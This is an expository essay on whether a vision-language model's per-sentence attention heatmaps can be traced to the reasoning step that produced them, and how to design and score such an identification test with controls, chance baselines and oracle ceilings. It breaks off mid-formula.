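# Can an attention map from a vision-language model be traced to the reasoning step that produced it?

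## What a step map is and why people read it as evidence

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. Many VLMs now write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers who publish this reasoning often print a heatmap of the image beside each sentence. The heatmap shows where in the image the model's attention fell while it wrote that sentence, and readers tend to take it as evidence that the sentence is based on what the image contains. An identification test checks an assumption behind this reading by giving an observer one unlabelled heatmap and asking which sentence it belongs to. No published study seems to have run exactly this test on whole chains of reasoning, so most of the evidence comes from related experiments.

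A user might show a VLM a photograph of a street junction and ask whether the cyclist in it may ride on. The model answers in four sentences, each of which is one reasoning step: "A cyclist is waiting at the left edge of the junction. The traffic light facing her is red. A delivery van blocks the lane beyond the crossing. So she has to wait." Beside each sentence is a heatmap, a copy of the photograph with a glow over part of it. The glow covers the cyclist in the first heatmap, the traffic light in the second, and the van in the third. The last sentence names no new object, and its heatmap is a blur across all three. Most people who saw this page would conclude that the model checked the picture as it went along.

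Written reasoning is often hard to verify because it doesn't specify which image regions support it. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) addresses this problem by training a model to write points and boxes into its reasoning. A heatmap needs no such training because the model already computes attention weights, and a researcher only has to save them.

### From patches to attention weights

A typical VLM has a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder divides the image into a grid of patches, say 24 by 24, and turns the 576 patches into vectors. The projector converts these vectors into image tokens, which are in the format the language model uses for words. The language model receives the instructions, image tokens and question as one sequence and extends it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each image token corresponds to a place in the grid, so a number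 assigned to the token can be shown as a colour over that part of the image, producing a heatmap. The correspondence is less exact than it looks in the heatmap because the encoder processes all the patches together, so the vector for a patch of asphalt may carry information about the bicycle next to it.

Inside the language model, tokens exchange information through attention heads, of which each layer has several. For the token at position $t$, head $h$ in layer $\ell$ computes a weight on every token $j$ up to that position:

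$$\alpha^{\ell,h}_{t,j}=\frac{\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

Here $q_t$ is the query vector of the writing token, $k_j$ is the key vector of a token it may draw on, and $d$ is the dimension of both vectors. The head computes them from the tokens' current internal states using learned matrices. The softmax makes all the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. The head then uses these weights to add up the tokens' value vectors, and passes on the sum. The weight on an image patch is therefore a share of a fixed total, which also includes the weights on the instructions, the question and the sentences written so far.

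### The step map

A step map condenses these weights into one picture per sentence. For a step $s$ with $|s|$ tokens and a stated set $H$ of heads and layers, it takes the mean attention on each patch $p$ and rescales the result so that the patches sum to 1:

$$a_s(p)=\frac{1}{|s|\,|H|}\sum_{t\in s}\;\sum_{(\ell,h)\in H}\alpha^{\ell,h}_{t,p}\qquad\qquad m_s(p)=\frac{a_s(p)}{\sum_{p'}a_s(p')}$$

Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, use the same mean over a step's tokens but skip the rescaling. When they score a map against a region, they divide by the value of the map's brightest patch instead. Rescaling discards the total amount of attention that went to the image, so a step that put 2% of its attention there gets a map as vivid as a step that put 40% there. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) keeps only that total, summing attention over all image tokens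 and averaging across layers, which gives one number per written token and no map.

The set $H$ probably matters most. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) first averaged over heads and layers, which gave sparse, noisy maps. They then looked for heads that put much of their weight on the image and concentrated it in few connected areas. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely studied open VLM, two heads in layer 14 ranked highest. Maps from three such heads were enough to draw a box around the object that a phrase refers to. On the validation part of the RefCOCO benchmark, this scored 86.5, against 87.0 for Shikra-7B, a model trained specifically for the task. The same model, given the same image and phrase, can therefore yield a noisy map or a precise one depending on which heads the researcher averages. Berger and colleagues used a different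 model and chose two heads in layer 22 of 36.

The map also depends on which tokens are used. Kang and colleagues use only the attention of the phrase's last token, reasoning that it has by then taken in information from the whole phrase, whereas a mean over the sentence counts "the" and "is" as much as "cyclist". A model predicts each token from the position before it, so "the attention for *cyclist*" can mean the weights at that word or the weights one position earlier, where the model predicted it. These two conventions share eleven sets of weights over a twelve-token sentence but none for a map of a single word.

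Normalisation can happen before or after averaging. Suppose one token in the step puts 0.40 of its attention on the image and another puts 0.02. In the formula above, the first token counts twenty times as much towards the shape of the map. Rescaling each token's weights before averaging would make the two tokens count equally, and the map could look quite different.

Finally, many published heatmaps are not raw attention, and a reader cannot judge a heatmap without knowing how it was computed. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) prints panels of plain attention next to panels of attention multiplied by its gradient, which measures how strongly the output would react to a small change in the attention weight. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) breaks the score of the next token down into a direct contribution from each image token and draws the positive contributions. The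 paper also compares several kinds of map by removing the pixels each map ranks highest and measuring how far the model's confidence in its own output falls, on a scale fixed by the untouched image and a blank one. A lower figure means that the removed pixels mattered more. With 30% of the pixels removed from captioned photographs, confidence was 73.5 using raw attention and 50.3 using the paper's own method. Grad-CAM, a standard gradient-based method, scored 78.3, slightly worse than raw attention, so using a gradient does not guarantee a better map.

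### Attention sinks

Some bright spots on a map have nothing to do with the sentence. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, reports that certain image tokens draw heavy attention in the same places whether the word is "knife" or "cup". These tokens are called attention sinks, and most of them lie in the background. Their internal vectors have extreme values in the same few coordinates as the start-of-text marker, a well-known sink in language models without vision.

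Performance hardly changed when Kang and colleagues blocked the text tokens from drawing on the sinks, but it dropped markedly when they blocked the same number of random image tokens. Sinks pass on small vectors, so a large weight on them moves little information. However, shifting that weight to other image tokens in every head at once left the model unable to produce usable answers. Results improved only when the shift was confined to heads that concentrate on image content. Sinks plausibly absorb weight that would harm performance anywhere else.

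Sinks therefore give step maps a large shared component, the part of the attention pattern that is the same for every step on a given image. Say the sinks in the street photograph take 70% of the image attention at each of the four steps. Any two of the maps then have at least 70% of their mass in common, even if the rest falls on the cyclist in one and on the van in the other. In print, the sinks would appear as bright dots and the cyclist as a faint tint. Other regularities can add to the shared component, such as a general tendency for attention to fall towards the border of the image. A researcher can delete the sink patches before rescaling, but that is another choice to report.

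### From a map to a claim of grounding

A statement is grounded when it depends on the image content it refers to. Readers of a heatmap may infer that a sentence is grounded because its map lies on the object it names. Gong and colleagues base a training signal on a similar inference. They measure what fraction of a map's mass falls inside a box that human annotators drew around the regions relevant to the question, and they hold that faithful reasoning should score high because the model then "actually" looks at those regions. However, the box is drawn for the question as a whole, so a chain in which every step had the same map would score perfectly if that map lay entirely inside the box.

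The inference bundles together three claims, about specificity, location and use, and they can fail separately.

Specificity means that the model's other steps on the same image have recognisably different maps. Suppose all four maps in the street example highlight the traffic light, perhaps because the question depends on it. A reader who sees only the sentence "the traffic light facing her is red" and its map will find a perfect match, but they match only because that sentence happens to mention the light.

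Location means that the map lies on the region the sentence refers to. A map can be specific to one step and still be in the wrong location. For example, if the map for the step about the cyclist always highlighted an empty stretch of pavement, and no other step's map did, that highlight would reliably identify the step without showing the cyclist. Researchers check location by measuring how much the map overlaps with a box around the object or an outline of it.

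A model uses a region if it draws on that region when it writes the sentence. A high attention weight does not establish use, since attention sinks can have high weights and contribute almost nothing. A sentence may also follow from earlier text, as "so she has to wait" does, whatever its map looks like. Research on explanation in language processing distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) notes that an explanation can be either without the other. A map that highlights the named object is a plausible explanation. Showing that it is also faithful requires an intervention, which means changing the image, the attention or the internal state to see whether the output changes.

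Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, concede that attention alone does not establish faithfulness. They therefore also replaced the image with a blank one, kept the reasoning text fixed, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. On questions about charts, it fell by an average of 0.06 for a Qwen2.5-VL model with 3 billion parameters and 0.97 for the version with 7 billion. Once the smaller model had the reasoning text, the chart had little effect on the probability it gave the correct answer. This test measures dependence on the whole image, so it cannot isolate the effect of the region highlighted in one sentence's map.

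People sometimes also treat a well-focused map as a reason to trust the answer. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) call this the attention-confidence assumption. For example, if a model is asked whether there is a dog and its attention falls sharply on the dog, people take this as a sign that its answer is right. Across 3,090 test items and three VLMs, the researchers found a correlation of 0.001 between the number of clusters in a map and the correctness of the answer. But covering the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered the accuracy of two of the models by 8.2 and 11.3 percentage points, so those patches did matter to the answers. The number of clusters measures only how scattered or compact a map is, so the near-zero correlation doesn't show whether answers are better when the map lies on the right object.

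The dispute over use is older than these models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested recurrent networks, an earlier design that reads a text word by word, on classification, question answering and inference between sentences. Attention weights agreed only weakly with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the effect of leaving the word out. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the output, and a search could usually find very different weights that gave practically the same prediction. In one negative film review, the emphasis could move from "waste" to "was" without changing the verdict. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak agreement but objected that the search altered the weights for each text separately, independently of the network that had learned them. They ran four tests of their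 own. Uniform weights did about as well as learned ones on some of the datasets, so those datasets could not settle the question. Retraining from eight random starting points showed how much attention normally varies. A whole network could be trained to make the same predictions with different attention, but the attention changed less than the search had suggested. Finally, they used frozen attention weights to guide a simpler model that saw each word in isolation. The original weights helped, while those from the network trained to attend differently did much worse on three of four datasets. They concluded that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation". *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) recounts later work in which the answer depended heavily on the task.

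Neither side had much reason to ask about specificity, because a text classifier of that kind produces one set of attention weights and one prediction per text, so nobody can match the weights to the wrong output. A VLM that reasons in sentences produces a map for every step on the same image, so a reader can match a map to the wrong step. The identification test addresses only the claim of specificity. It measures identification accuracy, the share of maps that the observer assigns to the right step. With $K$ candidate steps, guessing gives $1/K$, or 25% for the four sentences about the junction. The test needs only the maps and the list of sentences, not boxes or interventions. If the observer cannot beat guessing, the highlight over the traffic light supports the sentence about the light no better than it supports the one about the van.

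## How to build an identification test

Nobody appears to have published an identification test, so a researcher who wants to run one must build it from parts that others developed for related purposes.

The closest precedents come from image classifiers, which categorize photographs but write no text. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the gradient-based maps of that name, took photographs that contained exactly two labelled categories of object and computed a separate map for each category. Then 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk said which of the two categories each map depicted. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, a sharpened version of the method, and 44.44% of the time with an older technique, Guided Backpropagation. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 90 maps per technique, the lower figure is compatible with guessing.

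In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed people four predictions for one photograph, each with its own explanation, and asked which prediction was correct. People chose correctly about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers removed the names of the predicted classes because anyone who recognised the object could have picked the right name without looking at the explanation. An identification test asks which text a map belongs to, not which prediction is correct, but it can use the same layout of several maps of one image, a hidden label and a forced choice.

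### From a chain to a score

The researcher first splits the chain into steps. Berger and colleagues, who needed the same division for training, split at sentence ends and line breaks and label each piece as a plan, an observation, a deduction or none of these. The main test uses only observations, the steps that describe the image, because a plan or deduction may not have its own image region. In the street example, this removes the deduction "so she has to wait", which leaves three candidate steps and raises chance accuracy from 25% to 33%.

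The maps come from teacher forcing, which means running the model over a fixed text instead of having it generate new text. The model first writes its reasoning chain, and a single pass over the saved text then gives the attention weights at every position. Berger and colleagues point out that these weights are algebraically the same as those during generation, because each token can draw only on earlier ones.

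The researcher should choose attention heads and layers before the test, using images that are not in it. *AnswerMap* (2026) compared the attention map of every layer in Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open VLM, with the point the model gave for the object in question. Agreement was best at layer 15 and negative at the last layer, so the choice of layer can decide the result. But a researcher who tries every layer on the test images and reports the best one will probably beat chance even if the maps are meaningless.

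Next, the researcher removes the labels from the maps, shuffles them and gives them to the observer with the photograph and the $K$ candidate sentences. The observer can either match maps and sentences one to one or judge each map separately, and in the second case may assign two maps to the same sentence. Guessing gives an expected accuracy of $1/K$ either way.

Chance accuracy depends on the number of steps in a chain. If the researcher pools all the maps, random guessing gets an average of one map right per chain, so chance is the number of chains divided by the number of maps. For 100 chains of three steps and 100 chains of seven, that is 200/1,000, or 20%. If the researcher instead averages the accuracy of each chain, chance is 23.8% for the same data. The researcher should report which method they used.

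### A rule that measures overlap

The simplest observer is a fixed rule. A phrase-grounding model draws boxes around the objects that each candidate sentence mentions. The rule adds up the map's attention inside each sentence's boxes and picks the sentence with the largest total. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) uses a variant that sets values below a threshold to zero and measures the distance from the centre of what remains to the object. This would go wrong with a strong attention sink in a corner, because the threshold could delete the attention on the object and keep the sink.

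A map can be identifiable even if little of its attention falls on the right object. *Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, reports that on 20 sampled items an average of only 0.18 of the attention fell on the figures named in the reasoning, and interprets this as a failure of grounding. Yet if each figure received 0.18 of the attention in its own step and 0.05 in every other step, the rule could still assign every map to its correct step.

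The more serious difficulty is the component that the maps share. The invented example below has two steps, each referring to a different box, and omits the attention mass outside both boxes.

| Map | Mass in box 1 | Mass in box 2 | Box 1 minus mean | Box 2 minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.35 | 0.05 | +0.025 | −0.025 |
| Step 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.025 | +0.025 |
| Mean of the two | 0.325 | 0.075 | | |

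Both maps have more mass in box 1, so raw overlap assigns both to step 1 and scores 50%, exactly chance. Box 1 might contain a sink, or just something conspicuous. Subtracting the mean map leaves only what distinguishes each step from the other, and the rule then assigns both maps correctly. In general, with $m_s(p)$ for the map of step $s$ at patch $p$ and $u_j$ for the region that step $j$ refers to, the rule picks

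$$\hat{\jmath}(s)=\arg\max_j\sum_{p\in u_j}\left(m_s(p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{s'}m_{s'}(p)\right)$$

Computing the mean requires no labels, so it doesn't reveal which step produced which map, but the observer then uses the whole set of maps to judge each one. With two steps, each corrected map is the negative of the other, so the rule gets both right or both wrong. Subtracting the mean also leaves a difference between any two maps that are not identical, even if that difference is only noise. A margin of 0.025 in one chain is therefore not evidence, which would require a consistent advantage over many chains.

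Subtraction can fail when the sinks' share of attention differs between steps. In another invented example, the sinks take 0.70 of step 1's map, leaving 0.18 for box 1 and 0.12 for box 2, but only 0.10 of step 2's map, leaving 0.50 and 0.40. The means are 0.34 for box 1 and 0.26 for box 2. Step 1's map is 0.16 below the mean in box 1 and 0.14 below it in box 2, so the rule wrongly assigns it to step 2. It also assigns step 2's map to step 1. If the researcher deletes the sink patches and rescales before subtracting, the maps become 0.60 and 0.40 for step 1 and about 0.56 and 0.44 for step 2, and the rule gets both right.

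Researchers can use attention ratios to avoid having to find the sinks. *Bits, Not Boxes* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes the logarithm, for each patch, of the ratio between a head's attention under a question and its attention under a generic request to describe the image. A sink that adds the same amount to a patch's score before the softmax under both prompts cannot change how the ratios rank the patches within that head. This guarantee no longer holds if the researcher averages the heads before taking the ratio.

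Measurements by Fu and colleagues give an idea of how much a correction can matter. In Qwen3-VL-8B, mean attention peaked at the top-left image token on 89% of questions about COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The peak fell on the object the question asked about 9.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for a random token. Across several VLMs, their full method, which also weights heads and layers, hit the object on 72% of questions, compared with 22% for mean attention. These figures compare a question with a neutral prompt. For a chain of reasoning steps, the reference would have to be the other steps or a neutral sentence in the same place, and nobody seems to have measured how well that works.

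### A trained classifier

A classifier can learn to match maps to sentences. Given a map, the photograph and a candidate sentence, it would score how well they match, and the sentence with the highest of the $K$ scores would be its answer. Unlike the overlap rule, it needs no boxes and can pick up patterns away from the object, such as a map for the cyclist that always highlights the same empty pavement. If the classifier succeeds where the rule fails, this suggests that the maps are specific to their step but highlight the wrong location, although the classifier may also have found a shortcut.

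Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs*, trained classifiers on attention maps for a different purpose. They asked Qwen3-VL-4B about drawings of simple shapes, averaged its attention maps over heads, and fitted a logistic regression for each layer to predict the answer. The model gave the correct direction of an arrow between two shapes 92.1% of the time, but the classifiers stayed close to chance on this question at every layer. The model evidently had the information, so either the attention maps did not contain it or the averaging and the linear classifier lost it. If a classifier fails the identification test, the same two explanations would be possible.

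The same study shows a risk in splitting the data. Half of its images are copies of the other half with one element removed. The researchers kept 20% of the data for testing, but the paper does not explain how they chose it. A random split would put near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. In an identification test, all the chains on one photograph have to go in the same set, because a classifier trained on three maps of a street junction may recognise the fourth by its attention sinks.

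### People and models as judges

Published heatmaps are meant for people, so how well people do on the test is especially important. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) reports a forerunner of this test. It used a visual question-answering (VQA) model, an earlier kind of system that picks one of 1,000 fixed answers to a question about an image. Each of 280 workers saw a single question, such as "What room is this?", with 100 photographs. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. The first 50 photographs were for practice, and some workers learned after each prediction what the model had done. Some also saw an explanation, which was the model's attention map, a Grad-CAM map, or the model's confidence in its top five answers without the answers themselves.

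Without feedback, workers predicted success or failure with 62.66% accuracy, compared with 58.29% for always predicting success. They predicted the exact answer 21.27% of the time. Feedback during practice raised these figures by 13.09 and 29.84 percentage points, respectively. None of the explanations made a statistically significant difference, with or without feedback. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

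The maps could still have been specific to their questions despite this result. Each worker saw only one question, so nobody had to tell the maps for different questions apart, and workers might have done that well. The maps may also have held information that people did not use. A small neural network that received the question and a Grad-CAM map predicted the model's failures with 73.14% accuracy, against 65% for a network that received general image features instead of the map. Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn against comparing these networks with people, but the two networks can still be compared with each other.

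Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, examined why people do not benefit from attention maps. Their participants predicted whether a newer VQA model was correct with 57.18% accuracy without the maps and 56.87% with them. People tended to expect a correct answer when the map highlighted the regions that human viewers had looked at to answer the same question. But the maps matched human viewing about equally well whether the model was right or wrong (rank correlations of 0.32 and 0.31), so this habit could not help them. An identification test is easier because the observer only has to compare the map with the sentences, not predict whether the model was correct.

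An identification test has to score people's answers, because their confidence is not a reliable sign that they are right. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers on photographs with captions printed in them, and tested each network without captions to estimate how much it relied on the picture. Fifty people then judged from saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a prediction, whether the picture or the caption had mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

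A VLM can replace the human judge at much lower cost, but it needs controls of its own. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 VLMs which of several images was best on a named criterion, such as sharpness. The best judge agreed with the published claim on 68.6% of questions, compared with 32.2% expected by chance. The six judges that it examined closely kept 86–97% of their accuracy when asked only which image was better overall, so the criterion had contributed little. These judges also chose the same image regardless of the order of the options on only 20.4% to 64.7% of questions. When blank tiles replaced the images, their accuracy fell to about chance, as it should.

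All of this applies to a judge of heatmaps. The researcher should repeat each trial with the sentences in every rotated order, and also run a version with a blank map. If the judge beats the chance rate of $1/K$ with a blank map, it is using information other than the map.

### Distractors from the same chain

Filling out the list of candidates with sentences about other photographs, as one might when chains are short, makes the test far too easy. If "The traffic light facing her is red" appears among three sentences about a kitchen, anyone who looks at the photograph will pick the right one without needing the map. With one distractor from the same chain and two about the kitchen, an observer who rules out the kitchen sentences and guesses between the other two will score 50% on average, compared with a nominal chance level of 25%.

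Hiding the photograph does not solve the problem if the task is reversed, with one sentence to match to one of several maps. Attention sinks and conspicuous objects affect every map of an image, so maps from other images can look wrong for reasons unrelated to the sentence.

*StepBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents understand practical procedures, grades its wrong options by difficulty. The hardest are near-identical steps from other tasks, while steps from a different category of task are easier to reject and serve as a basic check. An identification test can use sentences from other images as its basic check, because an observer that cannot reject them is not working.

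A good distractor, however, describes a different part of the same photograph. A distractor that nearly matches the true sentence is the hardest for a reader, but it can't test a map if both sentences refer to the same place. For example, a map that perfectly marks the traffic light fits both the true sentence and "The traffic light facing her is green." Most of the other steps in the chain make good distractors because they describe other parts of the photograph. Where two steps share a region, the observer would lose some accuracy even with perfect maps.

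### Cues without spatial content

Steps of one chain differ in more than the places they refer to, and an observer can exploit these other differences. Total attention to the image is the easiest to remove. In the plots of Sinha and colleagues, untuned models attended to the image in short bursts near the answer, so a map with a lot of attention would tend to belong to a late step. Fu and colleagues separate this effect from location exactly. They compare a question with a generic prompt, but the identity also holds for two steps. Let $A_s$ be the total share of attention that step $s$ puts on the image, $m_s$ its rescaled map, and $\hat a_s$ its attention with all the text tokens merged into one. Then

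$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat a_s\,\|\,\hat a_{s'})=\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{bin}}(A_s\,\|\,A_{s'})+A_s\,\mathrm{KL}(m_s\,\|\,m_{s'})$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{bin}}$ does so for the simple division between image and text. The first term depends only on how much attention goes to the image, and the second on where it goes. Rescaling every map to sum to 1 removes the first. The researcher should also avoid a colour scale that shows the original totals.

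Position in the chain is harder to control for. *Step-CoT* (2026), a paper on medical images, shows seven successive maps that narrow from the whole image to the lesion. An observer could score well by sorting such maps from most diffuse to sharpest and pairing them with the sentences in order, without using the locations they highlight. Shuffling the sentences helps a little, although words like "then" still reveal the order. A stronger remedy is to require the observer to beat a baseline that uses only position, such as one that matches each map to the average map for that position in chains on other images.

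The researcher can also rearrange the observations, run the model over the new order by teacher forcing, and check whether the maps move with the sentences or stay with the positions. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) uses a similar control on text-only language models. In the very small model Qwen3-0.6B, attention to real and shuffled reasoning differed by only 0–6 percentage points, which the paper interprets as a sign that attention followed position alone. The drawback of this test is that the model would not have written the rearranged text.

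An attention map averaged over five tokens is usually more uneven than one averaged over forty, so an observer can match uneven maps to short steps. Taking the same number of tokens from every step prevents this, but it discards some tokens from the longer steps.

Box size causes a different problem. A uniform map puts 0.30 of its mass in a box that covers 30% of the image and 0.05 in one that covers 5%, so raw overlap favours sentences about large objects. This bias cannot lift accuracy above chance, because an observer that always picks the same sentence is right exactly once per chain, but it can hide a real signal. Dividing the mass by the area of the box corrects for it. So does comparing the box with random boxes of the same size, which *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) used to measure attention to the targets of many questions about one image. Since attention is biased toward the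 border, the random boxes should lie about as far from it as the real one. A classifier or judge may also pair diffuse maps with large objects, which raises accuracy without using location. Moving each map sideways by a random amount keeps its spread but destroys its location, so any accuracy that remains must come from something else.

A grey image can check for several of these cues at once. Fu and colleagues found that two prompts produce different attention maps even on a uniform grey image, partly because the prompts differ in length, and subtracted this effect. For the identification test, the researcher can run the same chain over a grey image and keep the boxes from the real image. Any accuracy above chance must come from the text. Some of that accuracy may even look spatial, because the words "at the left edge" could draw attention to the left of a blank image.

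### Chance and uncertainty

Comparing the result with $1/K$ leaves open how far luck could have carried it. The usual formula for a series of coin tosses does not apply, because choices within a chain depend on one another. With two steps and mean subtraction, for instance, the maps are right or wrong in pairs. A permutation test avoids the formula. The researcher keeps the observer's choices, shuffles the true labels of the maps within each chain, and computes the accuracy again. After $B$ shuffles, say 10,000, the p-value is

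$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels}}{1+B}$$

Labels must stay within their chain, because moving them between images would test whether a map belongs to its photograph, which is the easy question. A small p-value shows that the maps carry some information about their step, but that information could come from position or length. Evidence of spatial content requires a better result than both the position-only observer and the grey image give on the same chains.

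The margin of error has to account for the same dependence between maps. Maps from one chain share an image, a question and a set of sinks, and several chains may share an image. The researcher should therefore resample whole images. Each resample draws as many images as the test set contains, with replacement, and includes all the maps from each image drawn. The researcher then computes the accuracy, and repeats the process several thousand times. Berger and colleagues do this on a benchmark that asks two questions per image. Vu and colleagues, whose questions come from papers, resample by paper.

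Treating maps from the same image as independent can make the confidence interval much too narrow. Suppose an observer identifies 27% of 500 maps, five from each of 100 images, where chance is 20%. If the maps are treated as independent, the 95% interval is about 23% to 31%, which is above chance. If the observer always got all five maps from an image right or all five wrong, the interval would be about 18% to 36%, which includes chance. Real data will fall between these extremes, and adding images will narrow the interval more reliably than lengthening the chains.

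## The best accuracy an oracle could reach

On most reasoning chains, an observer could not reach 100% accuracy even with perfect maps, because some steps refer to the same region of the photograph and others refer to no part of it. A fairer ceiling is the region oracle, the accuracy the test would give if each map marked exactly the region its step refers to.

### Counting the regions

Suppose a VLM is given a photograph of a café counter and asked how much change the customer will get, and it reasons in eight steps. Three steps describe the price sign: "The sign lists coffee at 3 euros," "The sign lists cake at 4 euros" and "The sign says that prices include tax." Three describe other objects: "Two cups of coffee stand on the tray," "A plate holds one slice of cake" and "The customer is holding a 20-euro note." The last two are arithmetic: "The order costs 10 euros" and "She gets 10 euros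 back."

A perfect map for any of the three sign steps marks the sign, so the observer has to guess among three sentences and gets one of the three maps right on average. The two arithmetic steps have no region to mark. If their maps are blank, the observer has to guess between two sentences and gets one of the two right on average. The maps for the cups, the plate and the banknote each match only one sentence, so the observer gets all three right. That makes five right answers out of eight, or 62.5%, compared with 12.5% for blind guessing.

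In general, let $K$ equally likely steps fall into $m$ groups with identical regions, and let group $i$ contain $g_i$ steps. A map comes from group $i$ with probability $g_i/K$, and the observer then guesses right with probability $1/g_i$:

$$\text{region oracle}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{g_i}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{g_i}=\frac{m}{K}$$

The group sizes cancel, so only the number of groups matters. The result also holds if the observer must match maps and sentences one to one, because random matching within a group gives one correct match on average.

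Computer security researchers group cases in the same way to measure how much of a secret leaks, for example through an anonymity protocol, a setting Smith names in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) puts all secrets that an observer cannot tell apart into one group. It shows that a finer grouping never lowers the chance of guessing the secret, however many tries the observer has. Allowing two guesses per map raises the oracle's best accuracy on the café chain to 7/8, because only the sign group is too large for two guesses to cover.

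A researcher can place an observed accuracy $A$ on a scale that runs from 0 at chance to 1 at the oracle:

$$\text{rescaled score}=\frac{A-1/K}{m/K-1/K}=\frac{KA-1}{m-1}$$

An observer that gets 25% of the eight café maps right scores one quarter, because its accuracy is 12.5 percentage points above chance and the oracle's is 50 points above chance. If all the steps in a chain share one region, the oracle does no better than chance, so the score is undefined and the chain cannot be used to test whether maps follow regions.

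The rescaled score is only a convention. Zheng and Benjamini (2016), in *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error*, discuss a test similar to the identification test, in which a classifier uses a recording of brain activity to identify the stimulus a person saw. Accuracy in such experiments depends heavily on the number and choice of stimuli. They note that one published correction, which divides the gain over chance accuracy by chance accuracy, has no theoretical justification. That correction gives the café observer a score of 1, while the rescaled score is 0.25. The rescaled score has the advantage of a meaningful maximum, but a score of 0.25, a quarter of the way to the oracle's accuracy, does not mean the observer has a quarter of the information.

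The assumption that arithmetic steps have blank maps is generous. After rescaling, even a step that hardly attends to the image has a full map, and the maps of two arithmetic steps may differ. Whether such steps use the image at all is a separate question, and the main test leaves them out. Without them, the café chain has six steps in four groups. The oracle's accuracy is then 4/6, or 66.7%, and chance is 1/6, so an accuracy of 25% covers only a sixth of the distance from chance to the oracle. Some steps without a region will probably still be included, because the classifier that Berger and colleagues use to sort steps was right on 93% of a human-labelled test set.

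Real regions also often overlap only partly. A grounding model may draw slightly different boxes for "the sign" and "the sign above the counter", although a map could hardly distinguish them. The researcher therefore has to set a threshold, such as treating two steps as sharing a region if the overlap of their boxes covers at least 70% of their combined area. This does not always produce clean groups, since step 1 may overlap enough with step 2, and step 2 with step 3, while steps 1 and 3 do not overlap enough with each other. It is safest to report the oracle's accuracy at several thresholds.

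The oracle's accuracy also has to be averaged in the same way as the accuracy it is compared with. Suppose 100 chains have three steps and three regions each, and another 100 have seven steps and four regions each. If all the maps are pooled, the oracle gets 700 of 1,000 right, or 70%. If its accuracy is calculated for each chain and then averaged, the result is 78.6%.

### The best reader of the actual maps

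The region oracle depends on the sentences and the photograph, and would be the same for any model that had written this chain. The model's actual maps may miss the named regions, or they may contain information beyond them. The highest accuracy that any reader could get from the actual maps is the Bayes accuracy,

$$A^{*}=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{s}P(s\mid M)\right]$$

where $M$ is a map and the expectation averages over maps. For each map, the ideal reader works out how probable each candidate step is and picks the most probable one. If a map leaves the probabilities at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, even this reader will be wrong 60% of the time. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, note that this rule achieves the smallest possible error, but that researchers can rarely compute that error directly.

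The ideal reader must not have access to the model. A reader who could run the model over the chain could recompute the map for every step and find the match. That would give 100% accuracy as long as no two maps were identical, even if every map were meaningless. The probabilities $P(s\mid M)$ should therefore describe a reader who has learned from other chains how maps relate to sentences and photographs.

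A trained classifier tries to approximate this reader. Apart from sampling error, its accuracy on new chains cannot exceed the Bayes accuracy, so it gives a lower bound on the Bayes accuracy. If one classifier gets 25% and a better one gets 40% on the same maps, the lower bound rises to 40%. The region oracle gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the Bayes accuracy.

### From accuracy to information

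Mutual information measures how much a map reduces the reader's uncertainty about the step. Eight equally likely steps leave an uncertainty of $\log_2 8=3$ bits, so a map that settled the question would carry 3 bits. Fano's inequality converts an error rate $\varepsilon$ into a minimum amount of information. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, prove it for equally likely candidates. For a step $S$ and its map $M$, it gives

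$$I(S;M)\;\ge\;\log_2 K-h(\varepsilon)-\varepsilon\log_2(K-1)$$

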